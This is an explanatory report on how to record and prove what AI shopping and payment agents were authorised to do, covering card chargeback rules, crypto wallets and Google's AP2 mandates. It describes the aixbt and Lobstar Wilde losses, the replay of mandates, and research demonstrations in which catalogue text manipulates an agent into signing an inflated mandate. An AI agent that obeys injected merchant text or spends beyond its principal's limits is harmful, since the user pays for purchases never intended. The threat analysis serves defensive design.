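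Chargeback rules also give merchants a strong reason to keep records. Under Compelling Evidence 3.0, a Visa rule introduced in 2023, a merchant can contest a claim of fraud by producing records of two older, undisputed purchases on the same card. These must match the disputed purchase in at least two details, including either the device or the internet address. A purchase made by an agent running in a data centre may match neither. Even a match mainly shows that the same customer was behind all three purchases, which the homeowner would not deny, because her complaint is that she had told her agent not to buy.

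The card networks Visa and Mastercard both launched tools for agents' payments in 2025. American Express apparently went further. Evotek's *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?*, a technology vendor's blog post, reports that the company has promised to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents. The agent must be verified and have its own payment credentials, and the cardholder must authenticate before it can buy anything. If that account is accurate, American Express can identify the agent that made a purchase. How much the promise covers depends on what counts as an error. A purchase of the wrong item might qualify easily, but if a cardholder claims to have told the agent not to buy anything, American Express needs a record of that instruction or must take the cardholder's word for it.

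### The six banks' principles

On 22 September 2026, before most of the new restrictions, six banks published principles called *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. Two of the banks are American, Capital One and Bank of America, and the other four are NatWest, ING, ASB Bank and Commonwealth Bank of Australia. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) quotes their complaint that liability is unclear and that dispute processes "do not involve all relevant parties". In the shirt case, for example, a process involving only the bank and the retailer would leave out the only company that had the instruction not to buy.

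The banks propose auditable records of the customer's instructions, identity and intent, to help with fraud investigations, refunds and disputes. They also propose that liability should reflect where risks and errors enter a transaction, according to InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026). Each company would have access only to the data it needs, which could keep a retailer from reading a customer's entire conversation with her agent.

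This approach depends on detailed records. To find the source of the mistake over the roofer's deposit, an investigator would need to know what the homeowner wrote, what the agent read and what the roofer received. It is also quite different from Citi's approach, which puts the loss on the customer even if the agent made the mistake.

The principles are voluntary and have no timetable. According to The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles*, the banks plan another paper on how to apply them. In that paper, they would need to settle who keeps the record of intent. A bank would be more neutral than the agent's provider in a dispute over what the agent did, but less neutral when the customer is asking the bank for a refund.

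### Whether a fixed rule would be enough

Lawmakers or card networks could avoid many of these questions by deciding in advance who pays. If an issuer always refunded unwanted purchases by agents, the homeowner would get her $2,000 back without anyone examining her instructions. The Consumer Bankers Association credits the 1978 Act with giving people enough confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments, and suggests that private network rules could build similar confidence in agents.

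The case for paying claims without investigating them is strong when the payments are small. Suppose, with invented figures, that an investigation costs an issuer $40 and a quarter of claims are false. Investigating then saves an average of a quarter of the disputed amount, so it is worthwhile only for claims above $160. Paying a $60 claim immediately costs less than investigating it. Investigating the $2,000 deposit would save $500 on average, so the issuer would want evidence. A good authority record might reduce the cost of an investigation to $4, which would make investigating worthwhile for any claim above $16.

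An automatic refund also encourages false claims. A customer who regrets buying a sofa could say her agent misunderstood her, and without a record of her instructions, the issuer could not easily show otherwise. The share of false claims would probably rise as customers learned that nobody checked them.

If the customer always bore the loss, this problem would not arise and the bank would need no authority record. But the homeowner would then have to take her dispute to the agent's provider and prove what she had asked for, and the bank would have less reason to stop a suspicious payment. If the provider always bore the loss, it would have a strong reason to improve the agent, which it controls. Customers could still make false claims, though, and the provider would want records to answer them.

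Existing card rules suggest that records are still needed even when consumers have fixed protection. The card networks have promised cardholders zero liability, but merchants still collect delivery addresses and device details because they may bear the loss instead. The customer has less to prove, but the companies still argue among themselves over who pays.

Spending limits could do more to reduce the need for detailed records. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes accounts at the broker Robinhood that keep an agent's money separate, set limits and include a kill switch, but leave the risk with the customer. If the homeowner had put $100 in such an account, the agent could not have paid the deposit. She could have afforded to lose the $100, and the limit would have been a simple record of what she had allowed.

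A fixed loss rule therefore seems a reasonable substitute for a detailed authority record when payments are small, the agent is registered and somebody has agreed to cover mistakes. It is a poor substitute when the payment is a large business wire, because the loss could ruin a company and the other side has strong reason to contest it. Some payments may also fall outside such a rule. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower fees may send payments over new systems, including ones that use stablecoins (cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady value), where nobody may have promised customers a refund.

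## Agents with cryptocurrency wallets: a public ledger that does not record authority

An AI agent can also pay in cryptocurrency, without a bank or card issuer. Its wallet holds a secret key, which the agent's software uses to sign a transfer before sending it to a network of computers. They check that the signature is valid and that the account holds enough money, then add the transfer to a blockchain, a public ledger that many parties keep copies of. Changing an old entry is rarely practical, because the network would have to accept a different history. Usually no company can reverse the payment either, so the sender gets the money back only if the recipient returns it.

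The ledger is a strong record of actions because neither side can alter or hide an entry. Anyone can look up a cryptocurrency payment, whereas OpenAI could choose which transcripts its reviewers read. However, the ledger shows which key signed a transfer, but not what the key's holder had permission to do.

A typical entry on 3xpl (2025), a website for looking up transactions, shows a small payment made in April 2025 on a network called Base. The page gives the time, the block and the amounts to 18 decimal places. It lists three movements of ether, a cryptocurrency, and the second and third add up exactly to the first. One of those two is 1% of the total, which looks like a fee, but the page gives the transaction's purpose as "Unknown". The equivalent page from Helius for Solana, another network, has fields for the signer, the time, the balances and the commands that the network ran, but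 none for anyone's permission.

### The aixbt theft

aixbt is an account on X that comments on cryptocurrency markets, and its makers present it as an AI agent. On 18 March 2025, it lost about 55.5 ether from a wallet used to build model portfolios. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) and Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* both value the loss at about $100,000, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* gives $106,200. The difference probably comes from the price of ether that each used.

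The account posted that it "got baited into sending 55.5 ETH to anon", though Protos notes that the account also put the loss at only 30 ether. The account's maintainer, who posts as rxbt, denied that anyone had tricked the agent. According to rxbt, an outsider got into the agent's control panel and queued two malicious replies, which led to the transfer. The account later promised better security after a server migration.

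The maintainer was in a better position to know, but had a reason to prefer the break-in explanation. A break-in is easier to fix than an agent that any stranger can persuade to send money, and aixbt's token had fallen by more than 21% that day. No detailed technical account was available when The Block reported the loss, and its report left open whether it was a scam or an exploit.

If a stranger tricked the agent with a public post, the attack was a prompt injection. If an intruder used the control panel, the instruction came through the owner's normal channel, and the agent may have had no way to tell that the owner hadn't sent it. A log kept by the panel might have listed the malicious replies as the team's own. The ledger cannot show which explanation is right, because the network required only a valid signature from the wallet's key.

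### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

Lobstar Wilde was an agent run by Nik Pash, a software engineer, on a framework called OpenClaw. Pash describes what happened in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. In February 2026, he gave the agent an X account, access to trading systems and a wallet holding $50,000. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency named after the agent and put 5% of the supply in its wallet. The agent took to buying a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens for people who begged on X, which amused Pash.

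One user asked for 4 SOL (about $320 in Solana's own currency) to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of Lobstar tokens for him, then sent him every Lobstar token it had.

Pash blames memory loss. An overlong tool name had crashed the agent's previous session, and the step that saves important facts had not run. In a new session, the agent read its old conversations and resumed giving tokens away, but it had lost track of the millions it already held. It checked its balance only after buying more, found 52 million tokens and assumed it had just bought them all. This explanation is plausible but relies on transcripts that Pash holds. The agent could have avoided the mistake by checking the ledger's record of the purchase, which would have shown how many tokens it had just bought.

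The size of the loss depends on how one values the tokens. Pash puts it at about $450,000, while SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports about 53 million tokens worth $441,000. Both figures use the market price, which such a large sale would push down. SolanaFloor, citing ledger data, says the recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes, reportedly for around $40,000. Pash had not paid for the original allocation, and the wallet later held more than $300,000, partly because the publicity increased trading fees.

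What Pash had permitted is harder to establish. SolanaFloor reports that he told the agent to make no mistakes and wanted it to become a millionaire. In his own account, he told it to have fun, and after the restart he said it was free to continue what it had been doing. An exact copy of these instructions would show that Pash allowed gifts to strangers, but it would not show a maximum amount, because he never set one. He probably expected the gifts to be small.

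### Why the ledger entries look alike

Suppose an agent sends 4 SOL to the same stranger on three days. On Monday, its owner had approved the gift. On Tuesday, the owner had approved 0.4 SOL, but the agent misplaced the decimal point. On Wednesday, an intruder ordered the payment through the control panel. Each ledger entry shows the same sender, recipient and amount, and the network marks all three payments as successful. The times and remaining balances differ, but they do not show which payment the owner approved.

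An unusual amount can raise suspicion, but it does not show whether a transfer was authorised. Lobstar Wilde's transfer was more than 1,000 times the size of the intended gift and emptied the wallet of that token. A thief would probably have emptied it too, as would an owner moving to a new wallet. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt. Neither Pash's account nor SolanaFloor's contains evidence of one, but a staged gift would have left the same kind of ledger entry.

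### Rules built into a wallet

With a basic wallet, anyone who has the key can spend everything. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, considers this a poor fit for agents and recommends wallets that enforce limits. One such wallet keeps the money in a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that releases funds only when a payment meets its conditions. The table shows how four such rules might have worked in the two cases, and what evidence each leaves if a smart contract enforces it.

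| Rule | Likely effect in the two cases | Evidence of permission |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Could have stopped or reduced both losses, if it covered the asset sent | The owner's general limit and when it took effect |
| Approved recipients | Could have stopped the aixbt theft, but would also have ended Lobstar Wilde's gifts to strangers | The owner's approval of an address, though not of a particular payment |
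| Expiring session key, a temporary key with limited powers | Little, unless the key also carried a cap or a list of recipients | Which key the agent had, what it could do and until when |
| Second approver | Could have stopped both transfers, if the approver noticed the problem | Approval of that particular payment |

A second approver leaves the best evidence because each approval is for a specific payment. The other rules show only that a payment fell within a general permission. A session key also helps distinguish the agent's payments from the owner's, as long as the owner never uses the agent's key.

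Evidence of what an agent was authorised to do is public only if the blockchain records the rule or approval. A wallet company can instead check the rule on its own server before signing. The ledger then shows an ordinary transfer, and only the company has proof of the check. Some wallets also combine several people's approvals into one signature, so an outsider cannot tell that more than one person approved the transfer.

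Caps are also harder to set than they seem. A cap in SOL would not have limited transfers of Lobstar tokens, and Pash could hardly have set a cap on a token that did not exist when he funded the wallet. A cap in dollars would have covered the transfer, but the wallet would have needed a reliable price for a token only days old.

In the aixbt case, a cap would have helped only if the intruder could not raise it from the control panel. Gong therefore argues for placing firm limits as close to the wallet as possible, so that they still work if the software directing the agent fails.

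### What x402 and ERC-8004 record

Two newer systems add information that an ordinary transfer lacks. One of them, x402, lets software pay for online services, such as a single data request, usually in stablecoins. As Gong describes it, the agent requests a service and the seller's server replies with payment instructions. The agent prepares a payment, an intermediary verifies and settles it, and the server then provides the service. The exchange can produce a record of what the seller asked for and what the agent paid. The record does not show that the principal wanted the service, and the payment alone does not prove that the seller provided it.

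ERC-8004 is a scheme for public registries of agents on Ethereum and related networks. An entry can identify an agent and describe its services, and others can add feedback or claims that they have validated its work. This may help a seller decide whether to deal with the agent, but registration does not give the agent permission to buy anything. The entries may also provide little information about real agents. Gong cites Xiong and colleagues, who found that many entries were placeholders, and Mafrur and Khusumanegara, who found little activity behind most early registrations.

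### The evidence envelope

Gong proposes joining these pieces in an "evidence envelope", a single structured record for each payment. It would link the agent's mandate and budget to the seller's identity, the quote, the payment and a receipt for delivery. It would also include the version of the firm's policy in force, the later check against the accounts, and the outcome of any referral to a person.

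Suppose an investment firm lets an agent spend up to $5 a day on price data from approved suppliers. A supplier quotes $0.40, the agent pays, and the supplier signs a receipt for the data it sent. The ledger alone would not reveal whether the agent paid the wrong amount or bought from a supplier that was no longer approved. If the ledger showed a payment of $4, comparing it with the quote would expose the error. If the firm had removed the supplier from its approved list that morning, the version of the policy in force at the time would show that the agent should not have bought from it.

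Gong notes that no common standard for such records exists yet. The envelope need not be public, as long as the firm can reconstruct it and auditors can read it when required. Keeping it private protects confidential information but leaves the firm in control of much of the evidence. The firm could publish a hash of the envelope when it pays, but the hash would reveal only later changes, not omissions or false entries.

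The proposal also works better for purchases than for gifts. Lobstar Wilde's transfer was a gift, so its envelope would have contained an instruction to have fun as the mandate, and no quote or delivery receipt.

### Whether putting mandates on the blockchain solves the problem

*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) proposes that the blockchain itself should check the user's permission. The user might sign a mandate allowing an agent to buy up to three units of an item, at $100 each, from one vendor before a certain date. A smart contract holds the agent's money and pays only if the request includes the mandate and stays within its terms. The ledger then records a link between the payment and the mandate. For ongoing tasks, the contract can apply a standing rule, such as a limit of $10 a day for cloud services.

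This would be a considerable improvement, because the ledger could then provide good evidence of three of Janssen's four facts about delegated authority: that the user's key granted the permission, that nobody had revoked it, and that it was still in force when the agent paid. If revocations were also recorded on the blockchain, neither party could backdate one. Refusing a payment in advance also matters more here than with a credit card, because no issuer can return the money later.

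The fourth fact, that the act fell within the permission, is harder to establish. The contract can check the amount and the recipient's address, but not what the vendor ships. For example, it can check that a payment for cloud services goes to a listed company, but that company may also sell other things. If the agent reports that a $300 payment is for three units of the right item, the contract must accept the report or rely on someone else to verify it. If a false description is recorded on the blockchain, it stays there permanently.

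Acharya acknowledges that an agent could still act undesirably within its permitted scope. The paper's security analysis is qualitative, so it explains how the design should resist attacks but is weaker evidence that a working system would resist them.

The mandate is also only as reliable as the user's control of their key. Acharya argues that a thief would need both the user's and the agent's keys to make an unauthorised payment. But if rxbt's account is right, the aixbt intruder got the existing system to send the money and may not have needed to steal its key. If the same control panel could sign mandates, the intruder could have created one for 55.5 ether. The contract would have paid, and the public record would have shown a properly authorised transfer. Acharya's claim that a user could not deny authorising a payment therefore seems too strong. A user whose key was stolen could be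 worse off in a dispute, because the thief's mandate would be permanent evidence against them.

Public mandates would also reveal private information. A vendor who knew that an agent was allowed to pay up to $100 would have little reason to charge $80. The user could publish only a hash of the mandate, but if the mandate were short, the vendor might be able to guess it by hashing versions with different prices until one matched. Adding a long random number before hashing would prevent this. Someone would still have to keep the original mandate and produce it in a dispute.

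Acharya's solution is a zero-knowledge proof, which proves that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The agent could prove that a price was within its limit without disclosing the limit. But everyone could see the amount paid on an ordinary public ledger, so the largest payment would show that the limit was at least that high. Gong describes such proofs as a specialised technique that cannot replace a firm's own controls.

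Gong instead favours keeping simple limits in the wallet and more complicated policies in private systems, where a person can judge unusual cases. This is probably more practical for a company that doesn't want competitors to see its suppliers and budgets. But the company would then hold the fullest record of what the agent was supposed to do.

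## Signed purchase permissions: Google's Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is an open specification for purchases by AI agents. It turns the user's permission into mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy or pay. The agent presents these to the shop and the payment companies, which check them before the purchase goes ahead. Each company can keep a copy, so the record of what the user allowed does not have to stay with one company, whereas in Gong's private evidence envelope it would.

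*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh et al., 2026) reports that version 0.2 of AP2 came out in April 2026 and added rules for purchases made while the user is away. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in without passwords, and two FIDO working groups will develop it further. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* still described version 0.2 on 25 August 2026, though FIDO may have published a newer version since.

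### The five roles

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy printer paper from Alder or Birch, two invented shops, for up to $200 within 24 hours. AP2 divides the work of making and checking this purchase among five roles.

| Role | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, fills the basket and makes the purchase | The user's AI agent |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user the terms and obtains approval | A confirmation screen in an app |
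| Merchant | Signs the basket and checks that the agent may buy it | Alder or Birch |
| Credential provider | Checks that the agent may pay, then releases a payment token | The user's digital wallet |
| Merchant payment processor | Checks that the token belongs to this basket and processes the payment | The shop's payment company |

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* expects the shopping agent to run on a language model but forbids one in the trusted surface. The other three roles may use language models to communicate, as long as ordinary code does the checking. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model, including the user's own agent, as a possible attacker and aims to limit the damage a misled agent can do.

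### Two mandates for one basket

A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the agent shows it to the shop. A Payment Mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom, and from which card or account. The agent shows this mandate to the credential provider, which may share it with the card network. Because the mandates are separate, the wallet does not need to learn what the user bought.

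Each mandate has an open and a closed form. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase that the agent has not yet chosen, such as any of four products for up to $200. A closed mandate approves one exact basket or payment.

Alder signs the basket, and both closed mandates contain the hash of that signed basket, which links them. If a thief tried to use the Payment Mandate for another basket, the hashes would not match and the payment would fail.

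An open mandate also contains the agent's public key, so only an agent with the matching secret key can produce a closed mandate from it. The closed mandate contains a hash that links it to the open one.

Afterwards, the shop signs a Checkout Receipt and the payment processor signs a Payment Receipt. Each receipt records the result and the hash of the corresponding closed mandate. The shop must also issue a receipt when it refuses a mandate, so the records can show, for example, that an agent tried two unacceptable baskets before it found a valid one.

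### Buying with the user present or absent

When the user is present, a typical purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs it.
2. The agent drafts both closed mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface shows the user the basket and the payment. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates.
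4. The agent takes the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token.
5. The agent takes the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop, which compares the mandate with the basket it signed.
6. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to that basket and processes the payment.
7. The shop and the processor return their signed receipts.

If the user will be away, the agent first states what it thinks the user wants, and the user approves open mandates instead. When the agent later finds a suitable basket, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones. The shop and the credential provider check that the closed mandates stay within the limits of the open ones. If either does not recognise a limit, it must treat the check as failed, and it can ask for the user to return and approve the basket directly.

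AP2 acknowledges that when the user is present, an ordinary online checkout can often replace its process, because the user sees the final basket. The mandates matter more when the user is absent, as in the printer paper example.

### Turning the instruction into limits

AP2 can encode the instruction about printer paper, but the agent has to settle several details that the user left open.

| The user's words | How AP2 can encode them | Who checks |
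|---|---|---|
| "Printer paper" | A list of product codes and an exact quantity | The shop |
| "From Alder or Birch" | A list of permitted shops in each mandate | The shop and the credential provider |
| "Up to $200" | A limit on one payment, or a budget for several | The credential provider, and the card network if involved |
| "Within 24 hours" | An expiry time on each mandate | Everyone who checks a mandate |

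The shop matches products by code, so the agent must list product codes instead of writing "printer paper". Suppose it lists four cartons that the two shops sell and sets the quantity to one. It must also decide whether the $200 limit applies to each payment or to the total. The user almost certainly meant the total, but an agent that expects to order only once may well choose to limit each payment.

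Developers could also set the wrong spending limit by following the examples in AP2's documentation. The single-payment limit is in cents, so $200 is written as 20000, but the example beside that rule gives a maximum of 100.50. The example for the budget rule gives 1000.00, apparently in dollars. A developer who wanted a $200 limit but copied the wrong pattern could set it to $2 or $20,000. The $2 limit would soon cause orders to fail, but the $20,000 limit might go unnoticed until an agent overspent.

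### A valid $180 order and a further $60 order

At 11:00, the agent finds a carton for $180 at Alder. Alder checks that it is a permitted shop, that the product code is on the list and that the quantity is one. The credential provider checks that Alder may receive the payment and that $180 is within the limit. The mandates have not expired and the hashes match, so the order goes through and the agent receives both receipts.

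At 15:00, the agent buys a smaller carton from Birch for $60, perhaps because text on a web page manipulated it or it lost track of the earlier order. This carton is also on the list, the quantity is one, and $60 is well under the $200 limit. But the two orders total $240. Whether anyone notices depends mainly on how the agent encoded the limit.

| Party | If $200 limits one payment | If $200 is a budget for several |
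|---|---|---|
| The agent's signing software | Must not use the permission again, because Alder accepted the $180 order | Should refuse, because only $20 remains |
| Alder | Sees only the $180 order | Sees only the $180 order |
| Birch | Sees only the $60 order | Sees only the $60 order |
| Credential provider | May refuse, but does not have to | Must refuse, because the total would exceed $200 |
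| Payment processor | May refuse, if it handles both orders | Could notice the total only if it handles both orders |

With a single-payment limit, AP2 requires only the shopping agent to stop the Birch order, even though it otherwise treats the agent as a possible attacker. The specification addresses this by keeping the agent's language model away from the signing key. Ordinary code can hold the key, store the receipts where the model can't alter them, and refuse to sign for Birch. This should work if the agent's provider builds it properly. If not, the credential provider might still catch the order, but AP2 doesn't require it to.

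The budget rule is firmer because the credential provider must keep a running total. It could still fail if the user had allowed a card in one wallet and a bank account in another. Alder's payment might go through the first wallet and Birch's through the second, and the rule has no stated method for combining the wallets' totals.

An investigator with the documents for both orders could prove the breach afterwards, because both closed mandates lead back to the same open one. The documents for the Birch order alone would show a valid purchase.

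### Replay in version 0.1

The Birch order is a form of replay, which means using a valid permission more than once or in a setting where it does not belong. This can happen without an attacker, for example when an agent receives no reply from a shop and tries again.

In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), Lan, Kaul and their colleagues at eBay studied replay in a version of AP2 that Aviv and colleagues identify as 0.1. Lan's team found that the specification did not require a checker to remember which mandates an agent had already used. It also left it to deployers to ensure that an agent used a mandate only with the intended merchant.

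The proposed checking service adds two rules. It would use a one-time number in each mandate to ensure the mandate is accepted only once, and it would check that the task, agent, merchant and permitted action match those the mandate was meant for. In a simulation, the service stopped every attack with no false alarms, while a basic checker that looked only at signatures and expiry times stopped none. The service took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests a second.

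When the researchers tested each rule separately, the single-use rule stopped only repeated orders in the same setting, and the comparison of settings stopped only mandates redirected elsewhere. The 0% figure is less striking than it looks, because the basic checker had no rule that could have caught these attacks. The simulation does show that both rules are needed and add little delay.

Version 0.2 adopts much of the comparison. A closed mandate contains the hash of one basket, and the shop must check that this is the basket it most recently signed. The single-use rule is weaker, because the agent must obey it but the payment companies don't have to enforce it. Aviv and colleagues still list reuse of a mandate as a threat in version 0.2. They score it at 6.3 out of 10 for a single agent and 6.7 when several agents share the permission, just below their 7.0 threshold for a High rating.

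The check seems to need too little storage to justify leaving it optional. In a ten-second test at 10,000 requests a second, Lan and colleagues needed about 12 megabytes to record the mandates already used. At that rate, the 24 hours of the printer-paper permission would require roughly 100 gigabytes, which a large payment company could easily store.

### Reserving part of the limit before each payment

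*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sets money aside before an agent can spend it. All five authors are executives at ChainIT, which offers the system, so their claims about its benefits warrant some caution.

In the printer-paper case, the system would reserve $180 of the $200 before the Alder payment. It would then issue a credential that works once, for that exact payment. When the agent asked to pay Birch $60, only $20 would remain available, so the system would issue no credential.

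The reservation matters most when both requests arrive at the same moment. AP2's budget rule adds an amount to the total after approval, so a wallet that processed the requests in parallel could check each one against the full $200 and approve both, unless it took precautions. With a reservation, the request that the system handles first reduces the amount available to the other. Blackburn and colleagues point out that the same problem can defeat spending limits when people make the payments.

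Their system also leaves the original grant of permission unchanged. It records any later change or cancellation in a new, linked entry and checks before each payment whether the permission is still valid. AP2's guidance for agents' providers includes letting users manage their active mandates, but its list of checks for shops and credential providers does not mention cancellation. If the user cancelled the printer-paper permission at noon, an agent that never received the cancellation could still present a properly signed mandate at 15:00.

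ChainIT's approach works only for payments that pass through it or a partner that enforces its credentials. If the agent could also pay Birch with an ordinary card number, the $60 would never count towards the limit. The system would also need to release the $180 if Alder cancelled the order, or the user could not spend money that was still available.

### The wrong paper within the right limits

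Now suppose the $180 carton from Alder contains rolls of thermal paper for till printers, but the user wanted A4 sheets. Alder's catalogue called the product "printer paper, bulk carton", so the agent put the product's code on the list, and the user glanced at the confirmation screen and approved.

The order passes every check. Alder is a permitted shop, the code is on the list, the quantity is one, $180 is below $200 and only two hours have passed. The signatures are valid and the hashes match. Reserving the money first wouldn't have helped either, because the amount didn't cause the problem.

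AP2's claim of "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent from the user" is too strong for these documents. They show that someone approved a list containing this product code, but not that the user wanted thermal rolls. The mandate's standard fields don't include the sentence the user originally typed, so a later reader could not see how the agent had interpreted it. Luitel's proposal to keep the original words alongside the rule would help here.

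A shop can ask the user to confirm a request that is too vague, but Alder had no reason to consider this one vague because it received an exact code for a product it sells.

The limits still protect the user from much larger losses. If the checks worked, a manipulated agent could not have spent $2,000 or bought from an unknown shop. AP2's security section also makes this more modest claim, that the limits contain the financial damage even if the agent chooses badly.

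### The material that shapes a mandate

Aviv and colleagues' main finding is that AP2's signatures protect a mandate after signing, but not the material that shaped it, including catalogue entries, results from software tools and messages from other agents. An attacker who can influence that material doesn't need to forge a signature, because the agent will draft the wrong mandate and get a genuine signature for it.

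The researchers, from Ben-Gurion University and the software company Intuit, divided a purchase into five phases. They considered five ways of arranging the software, from one agent on each side to a marketplace and a tool service that both sides share. For each arrangement, they asked who might attack, through which part of the system, with what access and why. They identified 48 threats.

Each threat's score is the average of a standard rating for software weaknesses and a rating of how much using agents worsens the weakness, reduced by 3% because the attacks assessed were tests, not ones seen in live systems. Eight threats reached the High band in at least one arrangement. Manipulation of the material an agent reads before signing scored 7.2.

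No complete public AP2 system was available, so the team built its own and developed five demonstrations that together covered the eight High threats. In one, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. A dishonest merchant claims in its catalogue that the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming who will receive the money. The agent drafts a mandate with an $80 maximum and no limit on who can be paid. The user approves it, and the merchant later charges $80 for the same camera. Every signature is valid, and the charge is within the signed limits.

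Several things had to go wrong for this to work. Another part of the agent was supposed to compare the mandate with the user's request, but its instructions had been changed so that it accepted differences that seemed justified. The confirmation screen also showed the $80 maximum, described as room for checkout costs, so a careful user might have refused. The demonstration is convincing evidence that a valid mandate can differ from the user's request, but not that this would happen often.

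The other four demonstrations involve different weaknesses:

- Software tools shared by several companies fail to check which company is making a request.
- A credential provider that serves many shops releases one shop's payment token to another.
- An attacker gets the agent to use version 0.1, which lacks the newer protections against replay.
- A payment includes an unsigned claim that the customer has passed an extra security check.

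The researchers attacked a system they had built themselves, so the results show what can happen when these weaknesses exist, not how many real systems have them. They also did not test whether card networks or banks would catch the resulting payments.

### How reliable the threat ratings are

One person assigned the original scores. To check them, Aviv and colleagues asked eight people from universities and industry to rate 25 of the threats with the same method. Each person rated 15, and 111 of the 120 ratings (92.5%) fell into the same severity band as the original score. Agreement among the raters was 0.98 on one statistical measure and 0.80 on another, where 1 is perfect. The lower figure is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98.

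This is good evidence that different people can apply the method consistently, but weaker evidence that the ratings are right, because all eight raters used the same instructions and the paper's own descriptions of the threats. If the method gives too much weight to the use of agents, for example, they would all have repeated that error.

The researchers also compared their list of 48 threats with those found by another threat-modelling tool, which fully or partly identified 32 of them and found no others. This suggests that the list is fairly complete, although both analyses started from similar descriptions of AP2.

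Finding the weaknesses in a particular system may be harder than listing them. The team's scanner detected between 50% and 100% of the threats in its test systems, depending on the arrangement. When several agents worked together on each side, every part of the scanner missed the manipulation of material before signing.

### Narrowing the gap between limits and intent

Aviv and colleagues recommend that software treat a merchant's text only as information about the offer, never as a reason to loosen the user's limits. They also want the trusted surface to show the exact maximum, state plainly when a mandate allows payment to anyone, and reject a maximum above the user's limit.

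The trusted surface can reject an excessive maximum only if it gets the user's limit from a source other than the agent. The simplest way would be for the user to enter $200 and select Alder and Birch directly on the confirmation screen. If the camera buyer had entered $50 this way, the $80 mandate would have failed.

This works well for amounts and shops but less well for products, because few users know the product codes for the paper they want. A clear description and a photograph of each carton might have alerted the user to the thermal rolls. A list of four cartons is short enough to check, but a user who allowed 200 products would probably approve the list without reading it.

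### What the documents prove in a dispute

In a dispute, AP2 requires the person checking the evidence to repeat the original checks, recompute the hash of the basket and confirm that each receipt refers to the right mandate. If everything matches, the documents can settle only some questions about the thermal paper.

| Question | What the AP2 documents show |
|---|---|
| Did the encoded permission cover this product from Alder? | Yes, through the open and closed Checkout Mandates |
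| Did Alder offer this basket for $180? | Yes, because Alder signed it |
| Was the payment for this basket? | Yes, because both mandates contain its hash |
| Was this the only order under the permission? | Not from the documents for one order |
| Did the user ask for A4 sheets? | No; this requires the original conversation |
| Why did the agent choose this product? | No; this requires the agent's logs and the catalogue text it read |
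| Did the screen describe the product clearly? | No; this requires a record of what the screen displayed |

The documents would be more useful if Alder had sent the wrong goods. If the signed basket listed A4 sheets but thermal rolls arrived, Alder could not easily claim that the user had ordered the rolls.

AP2 states that the documents can be evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". For the user, this depends on whether the trusted surface displayed the terms accurately. In AP2's sample request to a wallet, for a $150 rabbit, the text to display and the mandates to sign are separate pieces of data, so someone has to make sure they match.

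### What the specification leaves out

AP2 sets no rules on how long anyone must keep the documents. If Alder deleted its copy after 30 days and the user complained on day 45, the agent's provider might have the only remaining copy of the Checkout Mandate. The parties also need to keep the exact signed text so that the hashes still match. Aviv and colleagues add that old signatures may become impossible to verify if a company changes its keys and nobody keeps a record of which keys were trusted at the time.

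AP2 also doesn't cover how to retrieve the mandates. The shop and the shopping agent can supply the Checkout Mandate, and the payment companies can supply the Payment Mandate. A bank investigating the thermal paper purchase would therefore need to ask Alder or the agent's provider what the user had agreed to buy. According to the AP2 specification, the basket hash in the Payment Mandate could one day serve as a reference number for requesting the Checkout Mandate automatically, but version 0.2 doesn't define how.

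The copies may also be incomplete, because the agent protects privacy by revealing only the parts of an open mandate that a checker needs. Alder might see the code for the thermal rolls but not Birch's name or the other three cartons. If one of those cartons contained A4 sheets for $90, Alder's copy would not show that the agent had passed over a better choice.

AP2 provides no dispute procedure. It does not specify who examines the evidence or who must prove what, and card rules and consumer law still determine who bears the loss.

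The protocol also leaves delegation between agents out of scope. Suppose the user's agent hands a purchase of office supplies to a specialist agent. The specialist cannot close the open mandate, because it contains the public key of the user's agent. The user's agent could sign the basket the specialist recommended, but the mandates would then show only the user's agent, with no record of the specialist.

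### One company in several roles

AP2 allows one company to play several roles, or even all five. The agent's provider could also run the confirmation screen and the wallet, and a shop could process its own payments. This may be convenient for users, but it removes some of the separate copies that make the documents hard to dispute.

The choice of who signs for the user matters most. An outside organisation, such as a bank, can issue a digital credential that the user's wallet uses to sign mandates. Alternatively, the agent's provider can get the user's approval in its own app and sign with its own key. The key in AP2's sample open mandates is called "agent-provider-key-1", which suggests that the provider signs them.

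As in Luitel's design, the provider's signature would not settle whether the user had approved the thermal rolls if the user denied it. AP2 requires the provider to keep the signing key away from the agent, which protects the user from a misled agent but not from a dishonest or careless provider. A signature from a bank's wallet would be stronger evidence, because the bank did not choose the rolls.

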